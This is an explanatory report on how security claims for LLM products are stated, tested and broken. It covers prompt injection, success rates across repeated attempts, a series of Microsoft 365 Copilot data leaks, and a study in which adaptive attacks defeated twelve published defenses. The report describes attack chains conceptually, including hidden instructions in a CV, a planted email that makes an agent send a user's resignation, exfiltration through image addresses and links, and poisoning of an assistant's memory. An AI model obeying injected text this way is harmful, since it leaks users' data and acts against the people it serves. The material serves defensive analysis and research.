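# Security Guarantees for LLM Products: How They Are Stated, Tested and Broken

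## What a security claim about an LLM product says

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. An LLM product is software that connects such a model to users, data or tools, such as an office assistant that searches a company's files. An agent is an LLM product that also takes actions with its tools, such as running commands or sending email. The companies and open-source projects that release LLM products usually make security claims about them, which are public statements that the product prevents, limits or detects some kind of harm by an attacker.

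Many of these claims concern prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in content the model reads to make its output serve the attacker instead of the user. Since the term appeared in 2022, vendors have responded with filters, special training, permission systems and disclaimers. How much a vendor can honestly promise depends on how a language model processes text.

### One stream of text

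Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize unread email. The product combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of the emails into one sequence of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word) and passes it to the model. The model computes a likely next token, appends it to the sequence, and repeats. Developers can put labels around the emails and train the model to ignore commands inside them. Both measures help, but the labels are only more tokens in the same sequence, and the training only shifts probabilities. Nothing in the model guarantees that a sentence from a stranger's email will not steer the result.

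*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, compares prompt injection with an older weakness, SQL injection. Programs use SQL to give commands to databases. In an SQL injection, a website pastes what a visitor typed into a form directly into a database command, and part of that text runs as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterized queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database never interprets that text as an instruction. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues in the article that language models have no such fix, because inside the model there is no data and no instruction, "only ever 'next token'". His example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides text in the CV telling the model to approve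 it, and the model may comply.

He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into using those privileges for them. On this view, the designer should assume that an attacker who gets text in front of the model can directly use every tool the model can, and should restrict the tools accordingly. The restriction works best when ordinary program code outside the model permits or blocks an agent's actions by fixed rules, whatever the model outputs. CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, is an early example.

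Two weeks later, OpenAI reached much the same conclusion about its own browser agent. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the company called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and likened it to scams against people. OpenAI had trained a language model as an automated attacker to find injections that worked on the agent. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI retrained the agent against the new class of attacks and shipped the update. The company found the flaw before it knew of any outsider using it, which is evidence that the method is useful, but this kind of search cannot prove that no other flaw remains. OpenAI acknowledged this limit, writing that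 the nature of the attack "makes deterministic security guarantees challenging".

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to produce output its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker may never open the product. Resistance to one attack does not carry over to the other. A model that refuses every request for help with a weapon may still forward a tax document to a stranger, because forwarding email is an ordinary part of its work and only the circumstances make it harmful.

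### Boundaries and best effort

A security claim means little without a threat model, a statement of what the vendor protects and what access, knowledge and resources the attacker has. For example, Microsoft promises to keep an ordinary program from tampering with the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. It doesn't promise this for a program that an administrator runs, because an administrator can turn the protections off anyway.

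That example comes from the *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, first published in 2018 and last revised in October 2024. The distinction in the criteria applies to any software, though they cover no AI product. When someone reports a vulnerability, Microsoft asks whether it defeats the purpose of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough to fix. If both answers are yes, Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance "where commercially reasonable". Otherwise, it defers the report to a later version of Windows by default.

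A security boundary is a separation the vendor commits to maintain, and crossing it counts as a vulnerability to fix. Microsoft lists ten for Windows, including those between different users' data and between virtual machines on the same computer. It also lists components that people commonly mistake for boundaries, and says that nothing counts as a boundary unless Microsoft has explicitly named it as one.

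Defense-in-depth features make an attack harder, but their design has known limits, and a bypass alone is not enough for Microsoft to issue an update. Microsoft reasons that the attacker still needs a hole in a security boundary, or another technique such as deceiving a person, to do harm. Examples include User Account Control, which asks for consent before a program changes the system, and address space layout randomization, which scatters code and data in memory so that an attacker cannot predict where they are. These are best-effort protections, and Microsoft does not treat their failure as a broken promise, though it keeps improving many of them and pays researchers for some bypasses.

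The wording of a security feature's goal does not show whether the vendor commits to servicing it. Microsoft states the goal of AppLocker, a tool for administrators, as "Prevent unauthorized applications from executing", but lists AppLocker among the features it does not intend to service. The word "cannot" appears in the goals of both security boundaries and best-effort features. Only a column headed "Intent is to service?" distinguishes the commitments from the aims. If a vendor writes "prevents prompt injection" and publishes no such column, its customers find out whether that was a commitment or an aim only when somebody reports a bypass.

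How a protection in an LLM product works often determines whether it is a boundary or a best-effort protection. In these terms, David C's point is that current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. A classifier, a model that labels an input or action as safe or unsafe, is sometimes wrong, so it can only be a best-effort protection. A file server's permission check can be a boundary because its answer doesn't depend on how the request is worded.

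### Five forms of claim

Security claims about software take roughly five forms, and what would show a claim wrong depends on its form.

An absolute claim rules out an outcome. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, as it stood in early December 2026, includes one about the outside services that users connect to ChatGPT: "App access in ChatGPT does not override permissions in the connected source system." A single document reaching a user who had no right to open it would refute the claim. OpenAI can make the claim absolute presumably because the source system enforces the permissions, with no involvement from the model.

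A statistical claim gives an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that reach the attacker's goal. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it published a rate of 1.4% for "our internal Best-of-N attacker" against the model in a web browser with new safeguards. The rate was 7.6% with the old safeguards and 8.0% for the model alone. Such rates depend a good deal on the kind of attack. A fixed test set is a list of attacks written before the test and not changed in response to the defense. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted with knowledge of the particular defense and is usually harder to withstand. Anthropic used an adaptive attacker and allowed it 100 attempts in each environment.

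A comparative claim is that the product is safer than some alternative. In its launch material, Anthropic also described Opus 4.5 as having "stronger prompt injection robustness in browser use than previous models". The company's figures support this for the models alone, with the rate of successful attacks falling from 13.8% for the earlier Sonnet 4.5 to 8.0% for Opus 4.5. With the new safeguards on both, the rates were 1.9% and 1.4%, a difference that could be due to chance at two or three thousand attempts per model. Comparative wording can also make a claim hard to disprove. In the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the technical report that accompanies the model), Anthropic judged that it performed "comparably to or better than" Opus 4.8 on the safety of agents. Only a clear decline would contradict that wording, though the company did report its largest gains in resistance to prompt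 injection.

A vendor can also remove the capability that an attack needs. OpenAI did so with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that it introduced for organizations in February 2026 and extended to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) states that the mode "deterministically disables certain tools and capabilities", meaning that it does so by a fixed rule, with no model judging case by case. With the mode on, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside the network that OpenAI controls. Agent mode and Deep Research, a feature that investigates a question across many sources, are turned off. The mode closes the usual routes by which an injected instruction could send the user's data to the attacker, but the instruction can still reach the model through a stored page or an uploaded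 file and spoil the answer.

OpenAI makes a stronger claim about how the mode works than about what it prevents. On its help page, OpenAI writes that the mode "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen", exfiltration being the removal of data to an outsider. It lists the remaining risks as apps that stay enabled, unforeseen combinations of capabilities, and new techniques. In administrator-managed workspaces, the mode does not switch off every connected app, and it does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) approved of the design because an attacker cannot use persuasion to get past a fixed rule, as they might with an AI system. He also inferred that ChatGPT in its default settings does not provide robust protection against a determined attempt to steal data. OpenAI had come close to conceding this in February, when it wrote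 that some network features carry risks that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address.

A claim by proof derives security mathematically from stated assumptions. Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a classic example from cryptography, lets two parties agree on a secret key over a line that others can overhear. Cryptographers have proved it secure "subject to assumptions on the computational hardness of the underlying primitive" (Herley, 2016, *Unfalsifiability of security claims*). The primitive is a calculation that is easy to do and assumed to be infeasible to reverse. Even with such a proof, the assumption could be false, or the running software might not match the mathematics.

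### Why a rate needs a count of attempts

Statistical claims are the easiest to misread, because an attacker who fails can usually try again. Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. That attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds of the next, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

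1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 1.4% success rate per attempt has a 13% chance of succeeding at least once when k = 10, and a 76% chance when k = 100. Even at p = 0.1%, a thousand attempts give the attacker a 63% chance, and sending a thousand emails costs almost nothing.

Measured results follow the formula only loosely. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's results from testing Opus 4.5 against strong attacks at several attempt counts.

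| Attempts | Formula, p = 0.1% | Formula, p = 1.4% | Formula, p = 4.7% | Measured, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 13.2% | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 75.6% | 99.2% | 63% |

The last two columns agree at first and then diverge, so the attempts were not independent. The most likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others, so repeated attempts soon succeed on the easy tasks and rarely on the rest. An attacker who learns from each failure can instead succeed more often than the formula predicts. The formula indicates the scale of the danger, but a vendor has to measure the success rate at several attempt counts to know what it actually is. The test also shows why comparative claims need caution. Opus 4.5 did better than its rivals, some of which failed as much as 92% of the time, but an attacker with a hundred attempts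 still usually succeeded against it.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers given 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. If the 15 attempts were independent, that would mean a success rate of about 0.13% per attempt. A published "2.0%" is therefore a much stronger result if it covers 15 attempts than if it covers one, but headlines tend to omit the number of attempts.

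The test setting can matter even more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that in a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, whose system card came out in February 2026. When the model used a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Quoting only the coding result would be accurate but would mislead most customers.

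A rate of zero should be read with the same care. The Decoder's headline about Opus 5 is based on a test of 129 browser scenarios in which no attack succeeded while two extra protective layers were on. Without the layers, the rate was 3.7%. If the true rate with the layers were 2.3%, 129 independent trials would still produce no successful attacks one time in twenty. That calculation covers only attacks like the ones in the test.

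### What an observation can settle

More testing reduces the statistical doubt, but Herley's paper points out that no observation can show that a system is secure. A secure system is one that will avoid bad outcomes. A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but the absence of one doesn't show that it is secure, because the break-in may not have happened yet.

A protective measure, such as a long password, is sufficient if every system with the measure is in the secure set. One break-in at a system with the measure refutes the claim that it is sufficient. The measure is necessary if every system in the secure set has it. Refuting that claim would require a secure system without the measure, but nobody can observe that a system is secure, so the claim can't be refuted. For example, Herley used a six-letter lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident,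 but a believer in long passwords can always answer that the theft is still to come.

Because of this asymmetry, people can cite each new attack as a reason to add another measure to the list of things everyone must do, but no evidence can ever justify removing one. Claims that a measure "improves" security have the same problem when users with it and users without it fare equally well. Herley compares ships with and without lifeboats, whose passengers have identical experiences unless a ship sinks. Such a claim becomes falsifiable if the vendor states beforehand when the measure should make a visible difference, and so which observation would show the claim to be wrong. These conditions have to be definite. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because the vendor can always reply that the attacker was not motivated enough, or was too motivated.

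A proof only partly protects a security claim from undetectable error, because it relies on assumptions about the attacker. If cryptographers wrongly assume that an attacker can't do something, a successful attack will eventually expose the error. But if they guard against an ability that no attacker has, nothing will ever show that the defence was unnecessary. Herley still considers proofs of sufficiency valuable and sometimes vital.

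A buyer can apply the argument to sales material. A lack of breach reports from customers is weak evidence of security, particularly for a new product. "You cannot deploy agents safely without our filter" is a claim of necessity, which the buyer cannot check. For a claim of sufficiency, such as "Our filter blocks this kind of attack under these conditions", the buyer can usefully ask what result the vendor would accept as a failure.

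In the NCSC's advice, David C tells buyers to beware of any product whose makers claim to "stop" prompt injection, and to look for suppliers who understand how they reduce it. By Herley's standard, a claim to stop attacks is better formed than a claim to reduce them, because one successful attack refutes it, but it is almost certainly false. The claim to reduce attacks is probably true, but it is nearly impossible to refute unless the supplier gives a figure, describes the test and specifies the kind of attacker. The more modest claim is an improvement only with those details. David C also suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for an LLM.

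### The same vendors' terms

OpenAI wrote in its February 2026 announcement of Lockdown Mode that "ChatGPT business plans already provide enterprise-grade data security". The phrase doesn't specify an attacker or a test, so no observation could contradict it. A vendor's contracts show which claims it will back with money.

OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025, since replaced, was more exact. In it, OpenAI warranted that its services would conform "in all material respects with the Documentation" and otherwise supplied them "as is". If help pages count as documentation, every hedge on a help page also narrows the warranty. OpenAI committed to a set of security measures and offered customers its audit reports on request. With a few exceptions such as gross negligence, it capped its total liability at what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months, and the cap applied to ordinary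 breaches of the security measures. It also disclaimed responsibility for security failures caused by third-party content. That might cover prompt injection, since injected instructions typically arrive in such content, but it is unclear how an arbitrator would read the clause.

Individual users are promised less. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, give no warranty "that any content will be secure or not lost or altered". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) explicitly disclaim warranties of security and privacy, and make the user responsible for the actions the product takes. For businesses, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, likewise supply the services "as is" and limit most liability to twelve months' fees, but they oblige Anthropic to protect a customer's content with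 at least reasonable care. Because this duty concerns the company's conduct, Anthropic could meet it and still lose the data.

Such disclaimers are common in software contracts and apply only as far as local law permits. They are not evidence that the security claims are false. Anthropic can believe its figure of 1.4% and still decline to accept liability for the attempts that succeed. But customers bear most of the resulting loss. Both companies' consumer terms cap total liability to someone on a free plan at $100.

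## Microsoft 365 Copilot: layered filters and repeated data leaks

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. When an employee asks it something, it searches the organization's emails, files and chats and adds the relevant passages to the language model's prompt. Because anyone can send an employee an email, the prompt can contain an outsider's text alongside the organization's confidential data.

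Microsoft has been fairly precise about which of its protections it considers guarantees. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have extracted data from Copilot despite these protections, so we can compare Microsoft's statements with what happened.

### What Microsoft promised

Copilot works with the access rights of the person using it, so it should not show employees files they couldn't otherwise open. *Architecting secure Gen AI applications*, a 2024 post from Microsoft's developer community, recommends this arrangement for AI applications in general, because it keeps malicious users away from data they have no right to see. The post also describes an attack in which someone hides a prompt in an incoming email or document, and the prompt runs "under the identity of a valid user". Permissions don't stop that attack, because the user is entitled to the data.

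Microsoft had a classifier for that case. In *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks*, Zarfati (2024) wrote that the new tool "protects applications powered by Foundation Models" from both jailbreaks and prompt injection. This claim was about a product for developers, not Copilot itself, and the sentence included no success rate.

In July 2025, a month after the first serious Copilot leak became public, Microsoft (2025) made a much more careful statement that divided its defenses into two kinds. A probabilistic defense makes an attack less likely to work but may miss some instances. A deterministic defense "can guarantee that a particular attack will not succeed", even when the underlying model is unpredictable.

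Microsoft counted three measures as probabilistic:

- standing instructions that tell the model how to treat outside text
- Spotlighting, which marks or encodes outside text so that the model can tell it from the user's request
- Prompt Shields, which Microsoft trains on known injection techniques and keeps updating

It described detecting injections deterministically as an unsolved research problem. It counted access controls and the blocking of known routes for sending data out as deterministic defenses. The access controls include sensitivity labels, which an administrator can use to keep Copilot away from certain files. Where neither kind of defense is enough, Copilot asks the user. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but a person has to send it.

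Microsoft expected some injections to succeed. Its boldest claim was that it designs its systems so that, even when one does, "this will not lead to security impacts for customers". It compared this approach with the measures that keep memory errors in ordinary software from becoming break-ins. Microsoft's own Windows criteria list one of its examples, address space layout randomization, as a best-effort protection, so the comparison implies a weaker guarantee than the quoted claim.

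The security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported that Copilot could leak data through images, and Microsoft had blocked that route with a fixed rule. Microsoft also said that when it fixes a reported flaw, it looks for variants and tries to protect against the whole class of flaws, a claim that later events would test.

### Three layers and their purposes

The classifier inspects incoming text. Its purpose is to keep injected instructions from reaching the model at all.

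A second filter removes links to outside addresses from the answer. A web address can contain text, so an address written by the model can carry part of someone's email to whoever runs the server. Images are more dangerous than links because a browser fetches them without a click.

The last layer is a content security policy, a list of the addresses from which a page may load content. The browser blocks content from any other address, so it should not contact the attacker's server even if an unsafe image gets into one of Copilot's answers.

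The link filter and the browser policy are fixed rules. Like any deterministic defense, they stop every attack they cover, but a gap in them is there on every attempt. Their strengths therefore can't be multiplied as if the layers failed independently. Suppose each of the three layers stopped 90% of attacks. If they were independent, only one attack in a thousand would pass all three. But an attacker who knew a gap in both fixed rules would face only the classifier, and would get through one time in ten. Ten independent attempts would then have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

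### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the startup Aim Security, told Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot send an employee's data to an outsider. Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim Labs published the flaw on June 11 under the name EchoLeak. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) described it as the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent.

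"Zero-click" means that the victim did not have to open the email or click on anything. The victim still had to use Copilot, because the attack began when an employee asked an ordinary question and Copilot's search retrieved the attacker's email along with other results.

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) lists four protections that failed together: the classifier, the link filter, the content security policy, and the feature that names the sources of an answer, which might have drawn the employee's attention to the strange email. *EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral, also describes a chain of bypasses that includes the classifier and the link filter. By the definitions Microsoft published a month later, the link filter and the content security policy would both count as deterministic.

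The attack could expose anything in the model's context at that moment. According to Ravia, this included the chat history, the names of the user and the organization, and anything Copilot had fetched from the mailbox, Teams chats, OneDrive, or SharePoint. To the lab's knowledge, no setting available to administrators could have prevented the attack.

The flaw received the number CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalog of vulnerabilities and a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reported that customers had nothing to install because Microsoft had made the fix on its own servers. This also leaves customers with little to check. The copy of the record at GCVE, a vulnerability database, has a dash in place of the affected version number.

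Aim Labs knew of no customer who had lost data, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed there were none. Microsoft's confirmation is stronger evidence than a lack of customer reports would be, because Microsoft runs the servers and can search its own records.

### The later disclosures

Varonis, a data security company, reported three more leaks in 2026. One of them, *Reprompt* (2026), affected Copilot Personal, the consumer assistant. Varonis states that it did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot. After the victim clicked once on a genuine Microsoft link, the attacker could keep questioning the victim's Copilot, even if the victim closed the chat. The researchers obtained a user's name, location and details from past chats, according to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026).

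Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a flaw in the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, again triggered by one click on a Microsoft link. Varonis' example takes only the subject line of an email, but a subject line can contain a login code, and the same access extended to meeting details and company files. The Next Web reports that Microsoft assigned the flaw CVE-2026-42824 on June 4 and rated it critical. Varonis had first encountered the entry technique in Reprompt and was surprised that it also worked in the enterprise product, which was supposed to have additional safeguards.

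In the August case, described in Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), researchers connected a Gmail account to Copilot Personal, and one click on a link made Copilot find a message containing a password and send the contents to an outside server. They also showed that a web page could add lasting instructions to Copilot's memory if the user asked for a summary of the page. Changing passwords did not remove these instructions. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) mentions a password leak from the same week but places it in Microsoft 365 Copilot. It is almost certainly the same case, and Varonis, which found it, names Copilot Personal.

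On December 3, 2026, the team behind EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, disclosed three new zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the attacks began when Copilot retrieved an unread email during an ordinary request, as in EchoLeak. The data then left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. The image route passed through Bing, Microsoft's search engine, according to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026). SearchLeak had also used Bing.

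| Case | Product | Finder | What the user had to do | Fixed | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Aim Labs | Ask Copilot a question | May 2025 | June 11, 2025 |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | Varonis | Click a link | By January 13, 2026 | January 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise | Varonis | Click a link | By June 15, 2026 | June 15, 2026 |
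| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | Varonis | Click a link | August 18, 2026 | August 18, 2026 |
| ReLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Cato AI Labs | Ask Copilot a question | September 17, November 11 and 15, 2026 | December 3, 2026 |

Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak and eight to fix CoSnitch. Varonis reported Reprompt in August 2025, according to Windows Central (2026), so that fix took up to five months. Customers did not know about the flaws while they remained open.

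### Working layers or a faulty design?

One can read this record as evidence that layered defense worked. Researchers had to combine several weaknesses to extract any data. SearchLeak needed three, one specific to AI and two of types long known to web programmers, and Varonis writes that the chain would have failed if any one of them had been missing. Each extra layer adds to the work of developing an attack. Researchers reported the flaws before any known criminal use, and Microsoft fixed them.

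Varonis saw no sign that anyone had exploited CoSnitch, but that gives this reading only limited support. Varonis also writes that the request carrying the stolen data looks like any other request Copilot makes to fetch a web page, so a customer's monitoring tools would probably have missed it.

If the layers were getting stronger, successful attacks should also become harder to carry out or require more of the victim. ReLeak required no more of the victim than EchoLeak had eighteen months earlier. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports Cato AI Labs' verdict that "too little progress has been made". Cato and Varonis both sell security products and gain from alarming findings, though Microsoft did patch what they found. The number of disclosures is a poor measure of a product's safety anyway, because it also rises when more people look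 for flaws and when the product gains features. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes other Copilot flaws, since patched, some of which involve the memory feature that Microsoft had added.

The other reading is that the fault lies in the design. Willison (2025) attributes EchoLeak to the "lethal trifecta", his term for a system that combines private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Ravia similarly argues that an email from outside the organization should never be able to direct the model to data from inside it, and he calls it a "scope violation" when one does. If they are right, blocking one route out leaves the dangerous combination in place, and somebody will find another. ReLeak appears to fit this pattern closely, with three routes out and three separate fixes.

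The design explanation is hard to avoid for EchoLeak and ReLeak, but it fits Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch less well. EchoLeak and ReLeak arrived by email. An assistant that handles email has to read messages from strangers, so this route stays open as long as the product does what people bought it for. In the other three cases, the attacker's instruction arrived in a link, and Copilot treated it as though the user had typed it. Microsoft could permanently block that route by requiring the user to confirm any request that comes from a link, and Copilot would lose very little functionality.

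The two readings are compatible, since layers can keep most attackers out while the design makes every remaining gap very damaging. But they lead to different advice about what to build next, and on that question Microsoft's researchers seem closer to the critics than the company's product record suggests. In the July 2025 post, Microsoft presented FIDES, a research system that uses fixed rules to control how information flows through an agent, as part of the groundwork for its next generation of defenses.

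### Which sentences survived

SearchLeak and ReLeak contradict the promise in Microsoft's July 2025 post that successful injections would not lead to security impacts for customers. EchoLeak came before the post, so it is not evidence against the promise. In the same post, Microsoft explained that it considers an injection a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as data theft. Microsoft later gave SearchLeak a vulnerability number and its highest severity rating. By Microsoft's own definition, then, SearchLeak had a security impact, even if the promise was meant to describe how Microsoft designs its systems, or nobody has identified a customer who lost data.

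Later incidents also weakened Microsoft's claim about variants. Microsoft had blocked data theft through images after Rehberger's report, and in July 2025 it cited that work as an example of its thoroughness. SearchLeak and ReLeak both sent data out through images afterwards. Microsoft had promised only to look for variants and may well have done so, but these incidents show that any search it made was incomplete.

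ReLeak also contradicted a more specific claim. Copilot can run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and Microsoft's documentation stated without qualification that outgoing traffic from it was blocked. AIAIAI.FYI notes that the block failed.

Microsoft's definition of a deterministic defense still holds after these incidents, because it guarantees only that "a particular attack" will fail. A rule can stop the attack it was written for and still allow a similar one. The company's more cautious statements also hold, but they were unlikely to be proved wrong. In its guidance for developers, Microsoft advises them to expect some attacks to succeed and warns that "No single solution is sufficient". In an article about attempts to manipulate AI assistants, Microsoft wrote of Copilot that in multiple cases "previously reported behaviors could no longer be reproduced". Every incident in the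 table is consistent with that, since Microsoft fixed them all, but customers learn nothing from it about the next incident.

The claim that Copilot respects permissions held up best. In these cases, Copilot never opened a file that the user had no right to open. The attacker used the user's rights, which is the situation the 2024 developers' post had warned about. Tighter permissions and sensitivity labels still help because they limit what an attacker can reach with those rights. Microsoft never promised that respecting permissions would keep outsiders from getting at the data, though an administrator might read the claim that way.

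## Twelve published defenses retested with adaptive attacks

In October 2025, fourteen researchers attacked twelve published defenses, including spotlighting, which Microsoft counts among Copilot's probabilistic defenses. Their paper, *The Attacker Moves Second* by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, later appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a major computer security conference. In the original evaluations, most of the twelve defenses had reported attack success rates close to zero. When the researchers designed attacks around each defense, most of the rates rose above 90%.

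The authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, two universities and two smaller organizations. Six worked for Google, and one of the defenses they broke, Model Armor, is a commercial Google product, so the results are hard to dismiss as an attack on competitors.

### Four families of defense

Prompting defenses change only the text that the model receives. Spotlighting marks outside text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. Robust prompt optimization (RPO) adds wording chosen by an automated search to make jailbreaks harder.

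Training defenses change the model itself. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train it to ignore instructions that appear in data. Circuit Breakers trains it to stop when it starts to produce harmful output.

Filtering defenses are classifiers that inspect text before or after the model processes it. The study tested Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor.

Secret-knowledge defenses depend on something the attacker presumably doesn't know. Data Sentinel tells a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the word, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. MELON runs an agent twice, replacing the user's task with a harmless one the second time. If the agent makes the same tool calls both times, text from an outside source probably caused them.

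The researchers left out designs such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because attacks on them were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios.

### What the attackers knew and how many tries they had

Most of the prompt injection tests used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office work with tools while some of the text it reads contains an attacker's instructions. Nasr and colleagues tested the two jailbreak defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and tested StruQ and Data Sentinel on text tasks without tools.

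The researchers used four kinds of attack. The first was gradient-based search, which uses a model's internal calculations, and they ran it only against RPO. The second used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model on the scores its attempts received against the defended system. In the third, a language model revised earlier attempts based on how well they had worked, and in the fourth, people attacked the defenses themselves.

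These attackers had generous access. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the section of each paper that explained the defense, and had 32 sessions of five tries for each case. When the search attacked a filter, it had access to the filter's verdict and confidence score for each attempt. The search had up to 800 attempts per scenario, though it usually stopped improving after 100 or 200.

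In AgentDojo, ordinary code checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, and an attack counted as a success even if the agent neglected the user's task. Scoring was less reliable when a model judged the result. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacker sometimes learned to get a high score without defeating the defense, and they warn against relying on such scores alone.

The human attackers took part in an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, including $8,000 for first place. Contestants wrote text for the agent to read, watched its reasoning and actions, and tried again. They didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defense. Human judges decided appeals when the automatic check seemed wrong.

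Human contestants and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the contestants, because up to several hundred of them attempted each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

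### The results

The table covers the eight defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested on AgentDojo. The "fixed attack" column gives the success rate of one standard attack from the benchmark, and the next column gives the search's success rate. The last column gives the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

| Defense | Family | Model | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
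|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Filtering | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Filtering | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | Filtering | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Model Armor | Filtering | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 90% | 59% |
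| MELON | Secret knowledge | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| None | | Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 57% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Retrained Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 96% | 73% |

Both rates in each row come from the retest, so they describe the same defense on the same model. The inventors' figures came from various models and tests. MetaSecAlign's inventors reported 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, close to the 5% that Nasr and colleagues measured. The original figure was roughly right for fixed attacks, but it did not reflect the 96% success rate of adaptive attacks.

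The other four defenses did no better. Reinforcement learning defeated StruQ and Circuit Breakers in every case tested. The Data Sentinel paper had reported that the defense missed almost no attacks. In the retest, the attacker made the model do the wrong task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense. The researchers also bypassed RPO.

PIGuard resisted attacks best among the defenses on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. A filter can stop more attacks by flagging more text, including harmless text. PromptGuard interfered much less with ordinary work but stopped very few attacks.

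On OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, with or without a defense, so a team using that test could truthfully report a 0% success rate for a filter that did nothing. The search succeeded 75% of the time without a defense, 75% with PromptGuard, 81% with Protect AI's detector, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Spotlighting and PIGuard probably gave some protection. Results vary a good deal between runs of the search, so differences of a few points mean little. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget of attempts would also produce high success rates against GPT-5 Mini.

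### Why fixed test sets give low numbers

Let s(x) be the probability that an input x gets past a defense. A fixed test set of n inputs estimates an average:

(s(x₁) + s(x₂) + … + s(xₙ)) / n

An attacker needs only one input that works, so security depends on the largest s(x) among the inputs the attacker can find. If a defense blocks the n published inputs, the average falls close to zero, but the maximum may still be close to one.

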